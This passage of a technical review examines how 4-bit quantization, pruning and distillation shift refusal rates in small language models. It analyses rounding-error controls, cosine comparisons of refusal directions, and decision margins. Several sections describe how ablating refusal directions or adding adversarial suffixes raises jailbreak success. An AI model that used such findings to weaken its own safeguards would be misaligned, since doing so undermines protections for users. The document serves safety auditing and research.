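| Gaussian | +0.01, −0.03, +0.043, +0.01 | −0.79, 0.30, 0.163, 0.05 | 0.054 |
| Half size, $W + \tfrac{1}{2}E$ | 0, −0.015, −0.01, −0.02 | −0.80, 0.315, 0.11, 0.02 | 0.027 |
| Double size, $W + 2E$ | 0, −0.06, −0.04, −0.08 | −0.80, 0.27, 0.08, −0.04 | 0.108 |

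The mirror moves every weight by the same amount as rounding does, but in the opposite direction. A shuffled build keeps the same error values within each group of 64 weights but assigns them to different weights. A Gaussian build replaces the error values with random noise, scaled so that each row of the matrix changes by the same length as it does under rounding. All of these builds hold their weights at 16 bits, so Kaya also ran $W + E$ in that form to check that the construction itself had no effect. This build closely matched the real 4-bit builds in how well it predicted text, and it reproduced both shifts.

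Kaya ran the full set on the two models that had shifted, using the test in which each had shifted. The table gives the paired shift in points.

| Build | Qwen2.5-3B, opening supplied | Llama 3.2 3B, jailbreak prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Real 4-bit build | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| $W + E$ at 16 bits | +4.8 | −10.7 |
| Mirror | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Three shuffled builds | +2.7, −1.8, +0.9 | −7.3, −1.0, −6.0 |
| Three Gaussian builds | +2.0, +1.1, −2.5 | +6.5, +0.3, +0.8 |
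| Mean of the six random builds | +0.4 | −1.1 |
| Half size | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Double size | +10.7 | −17.8 |

On average, refusal barely changed in the random builds, which is evidence against a general tendency in these models to shift one way when disturbed. Refusal in the real build was 5.8 points above the random builds' mean in Qwen2.5-3B and 9.1 points below it in Llama 3.2 3B, and both differences are far from zero.

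Comparing the real build with the mirror separates the part of the shift that reverses when the error reverses from the part that stays the same. The reversing part is half the difference between the two builds' shifts, and the constant part is half their sum. For Llama 3.2 3B, these are (−10.3 − 3.7)/2 = −7.0 points and (−10.3 + 3.7)/2 = −3.3 points, so up to a third of the shift might come from a general tendency to refuse more when disturbed. For Qwen2.5-3B, they are +4.6 and +1.6 points. The reversing part is significant in both models, although neither mirror's shift is significant.

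The change in behaviour grew with the size of the error. Kaya fitted slopes of +4.6 points per unit of error in Qwen2.5-3B and −7.2 in Llama 3.2 3B. The builds with doubled error predict text much worse than the real ones, so they are weaker evidence. The Llama build with halved error is more useful because its compliance with jailbreak prompts had already fallen by 5.8 points, while its loss on ordinary replies rose by only 0.005 nats per token. That is about a 0.5% increase in perplexity, which a routine quality check would probably miss.

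### What "specific to the rounding error" means

Kaya classed both shifts as specific to the rounding error. It would be easy to read this as a claim that rounding is more dangerous than random noise, and the controls don't show that. If compliance over many prompts responds smoothly to small changes in the weights, then to a first approximation

$$\text{shift}(aE) \approx a\,(g \cdot E),$$

where $g$ holds the sensitivity of the compliance rate to each weight and the dot product adds up the effects of all the individual errors. The size of $E$ limits how large the shift can be, and the alignment of $E$ with $g$ sets its sign and actual size. Random patterns align with $g$ in either direction, so their shifts average out near zero even when individual ones are substantial.

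Under the same formula, any fixed pattern of error would have its own slope, and its mirror would have the opposite effect. One Gaussian build raised Llama's compliance by 6.5 points, and its mirror would presumably lower it, but Kaya built no mirrors or scaled copies of the random errors. The experiment therefore shows that each shift belongs to one particular pattern of error. Testing whether rounding errors as a group behave differently from random ones would take many more draws. The six random Llama builds have a standard deviation of about 5 points, and Kaya's intervals don't capture this variation between draws because they come from resampling prompts. If the real error were a seventh draw from the same distribution, it would come out lowest one time in seven. The case for Qwen2.5-3B is stronger, since its random builds varied by only about 2 points.

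The shuffled Llama builds also need cautious interpretation. They shifted by an average of −4.8 points, nearly half the real shift. Shuffling preserves the average error in each group of 64 weights, so these builds may retain part of what caused the real shift.

Masud and Shefa (2026), in *Audit at the Precision You Deploy*, ran similar controls on a harmless trait and found even wider variation. They gave Qwen2.5-7B a preference for pandas by training it on number sequences written by a copy told to like pandas. Two 4-bit quantizers, HQQ and NF4, produced errors within 4% of each other in size, but HQQ strengthened the preference to about 1.3 times its 16-bit level, while NF4 cut it to about 0.3 times. Shuffling the HQQ error within groups produced preferences from 0.22 to 1.58 times the 16-bit level, so random rearrangements had effects as large as those of the real quantizers.

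A preference that Masud and Shefa trained openly, with text about pandas, stayed between 0.98 and 1.19 times its original level under the same quantizers. The open training also changed the models' weights less than the hidden training did, so the experiment can't show which difference kept the preference steady. If it was the openness, refusal might usually be steadier than the hidden preference too, because developers also train it openly. The experiment covers one model and two training runs.

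For some purposes, the kind of disturbance seems not to matter. Khan and T (2026), in *One Model, Two Precisions*, tested whether a small model's wrong answers are the ones that a lower-precision copy answers differently. Gaussian noise of matched size identified wrong answers about as well as rounding did, though neither did much better than chance. This is compatible with Kaya's result, because any small disturbance can change answers that were already close to the boundary, while a net shift requires more of them to change in one direction than in the other.

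### Other quantizers, other errors

Real quantizers provide another test because they produce different errors from the same original model. Kaya compared each quantized build with the original running in the same software.

| Build | Bits per weight | Qwen2.5-3B, opening supplied | Llama 3.2 3B, jailbreak prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default round-to-nearest | 4.50 | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| AWQ | 4.50 | +4.8 | +1.0 |
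| GPTQ | 4.50 | build failed | −5.2 |
| MXFP4 | 4.25 | −0.7 | −16.0 |
| Q4_K_M | 5.00 | −1.2 | +2.5 |

AWQ reproduced the refusal shift in Qwen2.5-3B but not the one in Llama 3.2 3B, while MXFP4 reproduced the one in Llama but not the one in Qwen2.5-3B. GPTQ gave Llama a smaller shift of the same sign, but its Qwen2.5-3B build was too damaged to use. Q4_K_M shifted neither model, although it changed 15.8% and 11.5% of their labels. Its extra half a bit per weight doesn't explain the lack of a shift in Qwen2.5-3B, because a round-to-nearest build with groups of 32 also uses 5.00 bits per weight and shifted that model by +4.1 points.

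Comparing the errors directly doesn't predict the outcome either. Kaya measured the cosine between each quantizer's error and the round-to-nearest error, where 1 means the same pattern and 0 an unrelated one. For Llama 3.2 3B, the cosine was 0.32 for GPTQ, which fits GPTQ's smaller shift in the same direction. But it was only 0.07 for MXFP4, which shifted Llama more than any other format. Two unrelated errors can both align with the weights that matter for refusal, and we can't tell from their overall similarity whether they do.

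Q4_K_M runs in llama.cpp, so the choice of baseline matters. Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026), in *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, measured how many answers change for reasons other than quantization in two models that choose from fixed options. Restarting the server or changing the software, batch size or low-level code changed up to 0.92% of 2,400 decisions, while 4-bit builds changed 3.5% to 5.8% relative to an unquantized model in the same software. The software effects could be larger in free-form replies, where one changed token alters the rest of the text. Kaya found no significant difference between the two programs when both ran the original models.

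These results help explain why audits disagree. Kadadekar found that seven of 11 AWQ and GPTQ builds kept their quality but refused at least 12 points less often, whereas Kaya's AWQ build of Llama 3.2 3B hardly changed and the GPTQ build complied less. The audits also used different models, prompts, scoring and software, so rounding errors may not fully explain the disagreement. Still, builds with the same model name and compression method can contain different errors, so neither study's result can replace a test of another build.

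Kaya's controls disturb every quantized matrix at once, 253 of them in Qwen2.5-3B and 197 in Llama 3.2 3B. The results therefore link each shift to the error as a whole, but don't show which layers were responsible or whether the error acted through the refusal direction. Builds with the real error in only some layers would help identify those layers, but Kaya didn't make any. The evidence is also limited to three small models, with the most probable token always selected in the main tests, and only two of the models shifted. For the third, Qwen3-4B, Kaya ran a mirror, two shuffled builds and one Gaussian build with the opening supplied, and all four stayed within 1.1 points of the original.

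## Does compression change the refusal direction itself?

Compression error could affect refusal in two ways through the refusal direction, the vector that separates harmful from harmless requests. Compression may rotate this direction, or it may leave the direction unchanged but shift the activations along it. Chhabra and Khalili tested for rotation in 2025, and their answer depends heavily on how one interprets cosine similarity.

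The cosine similarity of two vectors $a$ and $b$ is

$$\cos(a, b) = \frac{a^\top b}{\lVert a \rVert\,\lVert b \rVert}.$$

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, whatever their lengths. A cosine of 0.996 corresponds to an angle of about 5 degrees, 0.90 to 26 degrees and 0.35 to 70 degrees. Even 0.35 is a good deal of overlap, because two random vectors with 4,096 coordinates, the width of the Llama models in the study, typically have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero.

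### Directions in pruned and quantized Llama models

Chhabra and Khalili compressed two chat models, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. They quantized each model with AWQ and with LLM.int8(), an 8-bit method, and used Wanda to remove half of each model's weights. Wanda needs sample text, so they made two versions per model. One used Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions from which they had removed safety-related prompts, and the other used "Align", a set of harmful requests paired with Llama 2's refusals. They also pruned Llama 2 by magnitude, but left out the magnitude-pruned Llama 3 because it had lost too much general ability.

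Chhabra and Khalili repeated the extraction procedure of Arditi and colleagues in every build, using 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts to compute the candidate directions and another 32 of each to choose among them. Ablating the chosen direction made the builds answer far more harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Chhabra and Khalili concluded that a single direction still mediates refusal after compression, but the two interventions show only that each build has at least one direction that controls refusal. To test whether this was the original model's direction, they compared the vectors.

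The table compares their results. Positions count back from the end of the prompt, so −1 is the last token. Attack success is the share of 100 harmful requests for which the reply contained no stock refusal phrase. It is given first for the plain requests and then for the requests with an adversarial suffix, a string of text that tends to stop a model from refusing.

| Build | Layer and position in the original | Layer and position in the build | Cosine | Plain attack success | With a suffix |
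|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, original | – | – | – | 16% | 9% |
| LLM.int8() | 14, −1 | 14, −1 | 0.996 | not reported | not reported |
| AWQ | 14, −1 | 14, −1 | 0.996 | not reported | not reported |
| Wanda, Alpaca | 14, −1 | 14, −5 | 0.539 | 17% | 24% |
| Wanda, Align | 14, −1 | 12, −5 | 0.351 | 17% | 13% |
| Magnitude | 14, −1 | 12, −5 | 0.337 | 60% | 35% |
| Llama 3, original | – | – | – | 1% | 1% |
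| LLM.int8() | 12, −5 | 12, −5 | 0.990 | not reported | not reported |
| AWQ | 12, −5 | 12, −5 | 0.994 | not reported | not reported |
| Wanda, Alpaca | 12, −5 | 12, −5 | 0.902 | 4% | 13% |
| Wanda, Align | 12, −1 | 13, −5 | 0.732 | 1% | 4% |

Chhabra and Khalili used the large gap between the two groups of cosines to explain why pruning reduces safety more than quantization does. Their own figures give several reasons to doubt this explanation.

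### Does a moved direction explain the lost refusals?

Four of the five cosine similarities for pruned models compare vectors from different places in the network. In Llama 2, the selection procedure picked the last token of the prompt in the original model and the fifth from last in every pruned build, and in two of those builds it also picked an earlier layer. These vectors could differ even without pruning. The residual stream at layer 14 includes the outputs of two layers that it doesn't yet include at layer 12, and different tokens can carry different information. For example, Zhao and colleagues extracted their harmfulness direction at the request itself and their refusal direction at the tokens after it, according to *Minionese*.

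One easy control would be to measure, in the unpruned Llama 2, the cosine between the refusal directions at layer 14, position −1 and layer 12, position −5. If it were already about 0.35, the low cosines for the Align and magnitude builds would not be evidence that pruning had rotated the direction. Another would be to compare the original model with each build at the same layer and position. Chhabra and Khalili report neither control for these builds. The selected layer or position may have changed only because two candidates scored almost equally.

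The entry for Llama 3 pruned with Align also oddly gives the original's position as −1, although the entries for the three other Llama 3 builds give −5. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* also chose layer 12 and position −5 for ablating refusal in this model, so the −1 is probably a misprint. If so, the 0.732 compares the same token in neighbouring layers. Only the 0.902 for Llama 3 pruned with Alpaca is a like-for-like comparison on the published figures, and it suggests a real but moderate turn of about 26 degrees.

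The cosines also don't track behaviour. The Align and magnitude builds of Llama 2 have nearly equal cosines, 0.351 and 0.337, and the procedure chose the same layer and token in both. But the Align build answered 17% of the plain harmful requests and the magnitude build answered 60%, though some of that 60% may be incoherent text, since any reply without a refusal phrase counted as a success. The Align build lost almost none of its refusal even though its direction had apparently turned by 70 degrees.

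Among the Wanda builds, a higher cosine usually went with higher attack success, contrary to the study's explanation. Chhabra and Khalili measured attack success in four ways, the two in the table and two in which the attacker samples several replies, with or without the usual chat markers. In both models, the Alpaca build has the higher cosine, but its attack success was higher than the Align build's in seven of the eight comparisons and equal in the eighth. The sample text is probably the reason. With Align, Wanda judges the importance of each weight from harmful requests and refusals, so it tends to keep the weights that are active when the model refuses. That may protect refusal even if the best direction for controlling it changes. Two pairs of builds are weak evidence for any rule, but they are the study's only evidence on this point, and they don't support its explanation.

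The study doesn't report attack success for its quantized builds. Chhabra and Khalili tested behaviour only in the builds whose direction had changed, and relied on an earlier audit by Hong and colleagues for the safety of quantized models. So the study has no build with both an unchanged direction and a measured refusal rate, which it would need to show a correlation between the two. Later audits found AWQ builds of other Llama models that had lost many refusals, so we can't assume the study's quantized builds are safe.

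### How far two estimates of one direction agree

Varshney (2026) argues in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence* that we can't interpret a cosine of 0.996 without knowing the noise floor, which is how closely two estimates from different prompts agree within one model. The paper derives a formula for this noise floor.

Suppose the activations on harmful prompts scatter around an average $\mu$ and those on harmless prompts around an average $\nu$, with the same standard deviation $\sigma$ in each of the $d$ coordinates. The true difference $r = \mu - \nu$ has length $\delta$, and the ratio $\rho = \delta/\sigma$ says how far apart the classes are relative to the scatter. Now split $n$ prompts per class into two halves and compute the difference in means in each half, calling the results $a$ and $b$. Each class average rests on $n/2$ prompts, so its error has variance $2\sigma^2/n$ in every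 coordinate, and the difference between two such averages has variance $4\sigma^2/n$. The errors in $a$ and $b$ are independent. They cancel on average in the dot product, but they add to the length of each vector:

$$\mathbb{E}[a^\top b] = \delta^2, \qquad \mathbb{E}\lVert a \rVert^2 = \mathbb{E}\lVert b \rVert^2 = \delta^2 + \frac{4d\sigma^2}{n}.$$

Dividing the first by the second gives the expected cosine between the halves,

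$$\mathbb{E}[\cos(a,b)] \approx \frac{1}{1 + 4/\kappa}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{n\rho^2}{d}.$$

This floor rises with more prompts and better separated classes, and falls with more coordinates because each coordinate adds its own error. The formula is a vector version of an old result about the reliability of tests. Varshney argues that the work on compression lacked a measured value of $\rho$.

Varshney measured $\rho$ in Qwen2.5-1.5B, whose vectors have 1,536 coordinates, using 256 harmful and 256 harmless prompts. Across six layers, $\rho$ ranged from 33 to 61, which puts the floor between 0.978 and 0.994. Repeatedly splitting the real prompts at random gave values within 0.0008 of the formula's. However, $\rho$ depends on the prompts. Varshney's first set of harmless instructions included some that asked for a summary of "the given passage" but gave no passage. Repairing the set lowered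 $\rho$ from 40.9 to 34.3 in one layer and raised it from 52.5 to 56.1 in another.

Varshney says that Chhabra and Khalili's cosine of 0.996 for Llama 2 can't count as evidence of preservation, because their paper doesn't report the $n$ behind it. But the paper does divide 160 prompts of each kind into 128 for computing the direction and 32 for validation. Although it doesn't repeat the number beside the cosines, nothing suggests that it used a different sample for them. With $n = 128$ and $d = 4096$, only $\rho$ is missing for Llama 2, and it has to come from the Qwen measurement.

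There are two reasonable ways to carry it over. One keeps $\rho$ at its highest measured value of 61.33. The other assumes that the wider model separates the classes equally well in each coordinate, which keeps $\rho/\sqrt{d}$ at 1.565 and raises $\rho$ to about 100. For the first,

$$\kappa = \frac{128 \times 61.33^2}{4096} \approx 117.5, \qquad \frac{1}{1 + 4/117.5} \approx 0.967.$$

The formula describes two halves of the sample, with 64 prompts per class in each half, but Chhabra and Khalili used all 128 per class for each direction. Two fresh samples of 128 per class would have half the error variance, so the 4 in the formula would become a 2.

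| Assumption about Llama 2 | $\kappa$ | Expected cosine, two halves of 64 | Expected cosine, two fresh samples of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same $\rho$ as Qwen | 117.5 | 0.967 | 0.983 |
| Same separation per coordinate | 313.5 | 0.987 | 0.994 |

The reported 0.996 is above all four values. Repeated sampling in another model, Gemma 2 9B, gives a rough check on those values. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* found average cosines of 0.956 to 0.990 between directions from different samples of 32 prompts per class. By the same formula, samples of 128 would raise this range to about 0.989 to 0.997. These figures are probably a little high because some prompt pools were so small that two samples of 32 had to overlap.

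### Why shared prompts change the comparison

Checking whether the cosine exceeds the floor isn't quite the right test either. Chhabra and Khalili ran the same procedure on the original and compressed models, presumably with the same prompts. An unlucky choice of prompts would then push both estimates in the same direction, so the errors would not cancel in the dot product. If the two models were identical, the cosine would be exactly 1 however few prompts were used.

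So shared prompts could in principle hide a real turn. If both estimates contain the same error, and its squared length is $q$ times that of the true vector, then a true cosine of $c$ appears as roughly

$$\frac{c + q}{1 + q}, \qquad q = \frac{2}{\kappa}.$$

With $\kappa = 117.5$, $q$ is 0.017, so an observed cosine of 0.996 corresponds to a true cosine that also rounds to 0.996. For the shared error to lift a true cosine of 0.9 to 0.996, $q$ would have to be 24, which would require $\rho$ to be about 1.6 in Llama 2. The lowest $\rho$ that Varshney measured in Qwen was 33. Unless the two models differ enormously, the refusal direction in the quantized Llama 2 builds stayed within a few degrees of the original, at least as measured on these prompts. Varshney's advice to report $n$, $d$ and $\rho$ with every cosine is sound, but here the missing information supports the published reading.

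### Testing a build against its own noise

Varshney also tested for rotation directly, in simulated 8-bit and 4-bit copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B with 89 prompts per class. The simulation rounded only the weights, in groups. A noise floor taken from the original model would miss a source of error in the compressed copy, because the effect of rounding on activations varies from prompt to prompt. This extra variation could make the estimate of the direction less accurate, which would lower its cosine with the original even if the direction hadn't turned.

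Varshney therefore measured the floor within each build by splitting the 89 prompts at random 200 times and comparing the directions estimated from the two halves. If rounding has made the estimate much noisier, this floor also drops, and a low cosine with the original is expected. Varshney counts a direction as rotated only if its cosine with the original is below the build's own floor by more than twice the spread of the 200 splits.

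| Copy | Relative weight error | Cosine with the original | Floor within the copy | Floor within the original | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 0.006 | 0.9999 | 0.9827 | 0.9825 | no movement detected |
| 4-bit | 0.107 | 0.9647 | 0.9803 | 0.9825 | rotated |

For the 4-bit copy, the spread was 0.0052, which sets the cutoff at 0.9803 − 2 × 0.0052 = 0.9699. The measured 0.9647 is below the cutoff, and rotation is the most natural explanation. Extra noise explains little of the drop, because the copy's floor is only 0.0022 lower than the original's. The rule is also cautious, because the copy and the original were run on the same prompts and should agree better than two separate halves do.

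A change in the 8-bit copy of up to 0.0104 below the floor could in principle go undetected, so Varshney doesn't claim that the direction is preserved there. But the cosine on shared prompts is 0.9999, so a turn large enough to matter is unlikely.

The refusal direction in the 4-bit copy is rotated slightly, by about 15 degrees, so 96% of the vector's length still lies along the original direction. In the same copy, projections onto the direction averaged 93% of their original size. Cosine similarity can't detect this weakening because it ignores length. The difference from AWQ's cosines of 0.994 and 0.996 could come from the quantizer, since AWQ protects the weights with the largest inputs, or from the much smaller model.

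Both studies found that ablating a refusal direction suppresses refusal in quantized models, but neither reports how often those models refuse without an intervention. Varshney generated 45,000 replies from the original and quantized copies but withheld the refusal rates because the replies were labelled by a keyword matcher that nobody had checked against human judgement. The available evidence on quantized builds suggests that cosines are a poor measure of safety, since Kadadekar found cosines above 0.97 even in builds that had lost a large share of their refusals.

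### One refusal direction or several

Comparing two refusal directions by their cosine assumes that refusal has a direction to compare. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) dispute this in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*. They start from a random vector and adjust it using gradients, instead of averaging activations, until it meets three goals: ablating it makes the model answer harmful requests, adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones, and ablating it leaves answers to harmless requests unchanged.

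They then looked for whole regions in which every direction works. Given perpendicular vectors $b_1, \dots, b_N$, the region is the cone

$$\Big\{ \textstyle\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_i b_i \;:\; \lambda_i \ge 0 \Big\}$$

without the zero vector. They drew 256 directions from each cone and ablated them one at a time. In every Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 model they tested, they found working cones of up to five dimensions, although many directions in the larger cones worked poorly, especially in small models.

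Perpendicular directions can still belong to one mechanism. When Wollschläger and colleagues ablated a direction perpendicular to the difference in means, the difference-in-means signal also weakened in later layers, because the layers in between mix the two. So they searched for directions that could each be ablated without changing the others' signals at any layer. They found several, each of which broke refusal more often than a random vector did. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating four of these together broke refusal more often than ablating the difference in means.

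Vectors found by optimization might exploit a weakness that the model never uses in normal operation. To check, Wollschläger and colleagues trained adversarial suffixes to suppress one of the independent directions. These suffixes jailbroke the model 36% of the time, so text alone can affect that direction. But the group searched for all the directions using the same target replies, which it had generated with the help of the difference in means, so it is still unclear how separate the mechanisms are.

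In *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B to refuse jailbreaks and recorded its activations on the same prompts before and after training. They fitted a linear map $x \mapsto Wx + b$ from the old activations to the new and decomposed $W - I$ into perpendicular components, ordered by how much of the change each explains. The largest component predicted whether the model would refuse. Smaller ones responded to features such as role-playing or a fictional framing, and one in layer 14 appeared to help the model recognize PAIR, an automated jailbreak. Some components were almost perpendicular to the standard refusal direction but predicted refusal about as well as that direction did in some layers. Pan and colleagues infer that the standard direction is a blend of several features.

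If they are right, a high cosine can hide the loss of a minor feature. Suppose the original model's difference in means is (10, 1), where the first component lies along a main refusal feature and the second along a feature that responds to role-play. If compression removes the second component, the vector becomes (10, 0), and its cosine with the original is $10/\sqrt{101} \approx 0.995$. The build could have lost its defence against role-play jailbreaks entirely and still look as well preserved as AWQ's Llama models. If compression instead halves both components, giving (5, 0.5), the cosine is exactly 1.

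A low cosine can also exaggerate the damage. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* reports typical cosines of 0.4 to 0.6 between the directions for its 11 categories of refusal within one unmodified model. Adding any of them had nearly the same effect, raising refusal of harmful and harmless prompts together. Directions meant to capture the same contrast can differ too. In Gemma 2 9B, directions from a large training pool had an average cosine of 0.70 with one from XSTest, a test of exaggerated caution. That is lower than the cosines for both pruned Llama 3 builds. The pruned builds' directions came from the same kinds of prompts as the originals, so prompt choice doesn't explain why they moved. But a cosine of 0.7 doesn't imply that refusal has stopped working.

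Ablation separates the categories better than addition does. In the same Gemma model, ablating a direction from any single category reversed at most 14.1% of the refusals in a mixed test, while ablating a direction computed from prompts of all 11 categories reversed 81.1%. This favours a shared core with additional parts over both a single direction and 11 unrelated ones. For a compressed model, a comparison based on one set of harmful prompts therefore covers only one mixture of these parts. Comparing a separate direction for each kind of request, or a subspace that contains several, would detect more.

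### Comparing a distilled student with its teacher

A cosine may not be a valid way to compare a distilled student's refusal direction with its teacher's. If the student's vectors have fewer entries than the teacher's, the cosine is undefined. Even when the widths match, it has no inherent meaning because, as *Circuit Distillation* (2025) points out, the coordinate system inside a network is arbitrary. For example, if the teacher's direction is (0.6, 0.8) and the student does exactly the same computation in coordinates turned by 90 degrees, the student's direction is (−0.8, 0.6) and the cosine is 0. Quantized and pruned models avoid this problem because they inherit the original's weights and therefore its coordinates. A student made by deleting layers from its teacher also starts in the teacher's coordinates, but further training can shift them.

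Comparing a freshly trained student with its teacher first requires a map between their activation spaces. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) describes how to build one by running both models on the same texts, choosing layers at a similar relative depth, and fitting a matrix $A$ and an offset $p$ that bring $A\,h_S + p$ as close as possible to $h_T$, where $h_S$ and $h_T$ are the activations of the source and target models. A direction is a difference between activations, so the offset cancels and $A$ alone maps the direction into the target space, as *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) explains.

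The choice of texts is critical. Suppose the fitting texts include harmful and harmless requests, and the map correctly reproduces the average target activation for each. Then

$$\mu_T - \nu_T = (A\mu_S + p) - (A\nu_S + p) = A(\mu_S - \nu_S).$$

The translated direction matches the target's own direction by construction, so a cosine of 1 wouldn't be evidence that the models represent refusal alike. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* avoids this problem by leaving texts about the concept out of the data used to fit the map. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) restricts the map to rotations, so it can't create a refusal direction that the source lacks. Removing the rotated refusal direction raised attack success in every non-transformer architecture tested, while a random direction sent through the same map as a control had much less effect. This is encouraging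 for the method, but the models weren't teacher-student pairs.

No published study appears to have compared a teacher's refusal direction with its distilled student's in this way. The closest is *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026), which compares each student with the same model before distillation. Both are therefore in the same coordinate system, but the comparison measures how training changed the student, not what carried over from the teacher. In intervention tests on 40 harmful prompts, adding the pre-distillation refusal direction to students distilled without the chat template lowered attack success in the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. Ablating the direction in students distilled with the template raised attack success in Gemma and Qwen but lowered it in Llama, a decrease that the paper doesn't count as better safety.

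*Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026) tests whether lost refusal can pass from a teacher to a student through harmless text. It weakens the teacher's refusal direction by varying amounts, has the teacher answer only harmless prompts, trains students on the answers, and measures how much of the teacher's rise in attack success reappears in each student. It evaluates the students by their replies and does not measure their own refusal directions.

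## Do shifts along the refusal direction track what the model does?

To measure how far compression moves activations along a fixed refusal direction, researchers take the direction $\hat{r}$ from the original model, run the same prompt through the original and the build, and compute the change in projection,

$$\Delta p = \hat{r}^\top (x_b - x_o),$$

where $x_b$ and $x_o$ are the activations of the build and the original at the same layer and position. A negative value means that the refusal signal on that prompt is weaker in the build.

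With a refusal direction of (0.6, 0.8), an original activation of (5, 10) has a projection of 11. If the build's activation is (4.2, 9.6), it differs from the original by (−0.8, −0.4), which changes the projection by 0.6 × (−0.8) + 0.8 × (−0.4) = −0.80. If compression adds this same difference to the activation on every prompt, harmful or harmless, both averages in the difference in means shift equally, so the vector between them stays the same. The build's refusal direction then has the same length as the original's and a cosine of exactly 1 with it, although every projection has dropped by 0.80.

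The effect of such a drop depends on how close the prompts' original projections were to the refusal threshold. Suppose a model refuses whenever the projection is above 8, and five harmful prompts have projections of 11, 9.5, 8.6, 8.3 and 7. The original model refuses the first four. In the build, each projection is 0.8 lower, so it refuses only the first two. If the projections had started at 14, 13, 12, 11 and 7, the same drop would have changed no decisions.

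### Projections and decision margins

Real models don't apply a fixed threshold to one projection. They compare the probabilities of possible next tokens, so a better measure of how firmly a model refuses is its decision margin, for example the log-probability of an opening that refuses minus that of an opening that complies. As a rough approximation, the margin is

$$m \approx \beta\,\hat{r}^\top x + c(x), \qquad \text{so} \qquad \Delta m \approx \beta\,\Delta p + \Delta c,$$

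where $\beta$ is the strength with which the projection pushes towards refusal and $c$ stands for everything else that affects the decision. The change in projection can predict refusals only if changes in $c$ are small or cancel out over many prompts.

Most research on margins measures them at the output and doesn't ask which activations produced them. Dutta and colleagues explained changed answers in compressed models by small margins in 2024, according to *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026). *The Vulnerability Window* turns this idea into a formula. If quantization adds a random error with standard deviation $\sigma$ to a margin $m$, the decision flips with probability

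$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{|m|}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a normal distribution below $z$. A decision with a margin of $2\sigma$ flips 2.3% of the time, and one with a margin of $\sigma$ flips 15.9% of the time. The formula predicted somewhat too many flips in reward models that output a single score. But it predicted too few in two of six settings where a language model acted as the judge. For a 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B judge it gave 23.6%, against an observed 37.6%, because decisions with margins of three to five $\sigma$ also flipped.

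Quantization may shrink margins instead of adding random noise to them. According to Kaya's summary, Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama (2026) found this in a study of sixteen models, *Which Decisions Low-Bit Quantization Breaks, and How to Predict Them*, and also found that quantization affects some kinds of decision more than others. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) describes the proposed shrinkage as roughly linear. If that means multiplying every margin by a constant between 0 and 1, shrinkage can't flip a decision by itself, because the margin keeps its sign. But it does make decisions easier for other errors to flip. Halving a margin of $2\sigma$ raises the chance of a flip from 2.3% to 15.9%.

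Razan and Shivam (2026) studied refusal specifically in *A First-Order Theory of Decision Flips Under Post-Training Quantization*. According to Kaya, they compared real 4-bit error with random weight noise and measured the margin at the first token of the reply. The refusals that broke had the weakest margins in the original model, as in the five-prompt example. But the noise model predicted fewer flips than real quantization caused. These results make it plausible that a small drop in projection could make a model lose its weakest refusals. Testing this requires measuring projections and behaviour in the same builds.

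### Projections in two models whose behaviour shifted

For the two models whose refusals had shifted at 4 bits, Kaya recorded each build's activation at the point where the model begins to write, either after the supplied opening or directly after a jailbreak prompt, and projected it onto the original model's refusal direction. If the direction explained the shifts, the projection should have fallen where Qwen2.5-3B became more compliant and risen where Llama 3.2 3B became less compliant.

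| 4-bit build and test | Change in projection | Change in compliance (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, opening supplied | −0.80 | +6.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, jailbreak prompts | −1.42 | −2.3 (not significant) |
| Llama 3.2 3B, jailbreak prompts | +0.13 | −10.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, opening supplied | +0.11 | 0.0 |

In the two tests where behaviour shifted, the projection moved in the predicted direction. The mirror builds, which reverse the sign of every rounding error, moved it the other way, by +0.13 in Qwen2.5-3B and −0.13 in Llama. But each model's projection also moved in the test where its behaviour didn't shift, and in Qwen2.5-3B it moved almost twice as far.

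The Qwen2.5-3B results are hard to reconcile with a simple threshold. With the opening supplied, a 0.80 drop in projection went with a 6.2-point rise in compliance, or about 7.8 points per unit. At that rate, the 1.42 drop on the jailbreak prompts should have raised compliance by about 11 points, but the 95% interval for the actual change has an upper limit of +2.0.

Many jailbreak prompts of this kind seem to lie near the threshold, so a shortage of them is unlikely to explain why the larger drop had no effect. On the 200 jailbreak prompts in Kaya's development set, the original Qwen2.5-3B complied 48.5% of the time, and the 4-bit build received a different label on 48 of them, 29 towards compliance and 19 away from it. It is more likely that other parts of the activation offset the drop, or that the projection matters less at the end of a jailbreak prompt than it does eight tokens into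 a compliant reply.

Differences among the Qwen2.5-3B builds don't follow the projection closely either. Across 15 builds with the opening supplied, the rank correlation between the change in projection and the change in compliance was −0.44 (p = 0.10). The negative sign matches the prediction, but the projection fell by 0.66 in one build with Gaussian noise and by 0.61 in the MXFP4 build, and neither became more compliant. At 7.8 points per unit of projection, the MXFP4 build's compliance should have risen by about 4.7 points, but it fell by 0.7, and the upper end of the interval was +2.7.

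Part of the drop may come from disturbing this model in any way. The real error lowered the projection by 0.80, while its mirror raised it by only 0.13. Splitting the drop in the same way as the behavioural shifts gives −0.47 for the part that reverses with the error and −0.34 for the part that doesn't. The second part, about 40% of the drop, would explain why random noise also lowers the projection, but it doesn't help show what one particular build lost.

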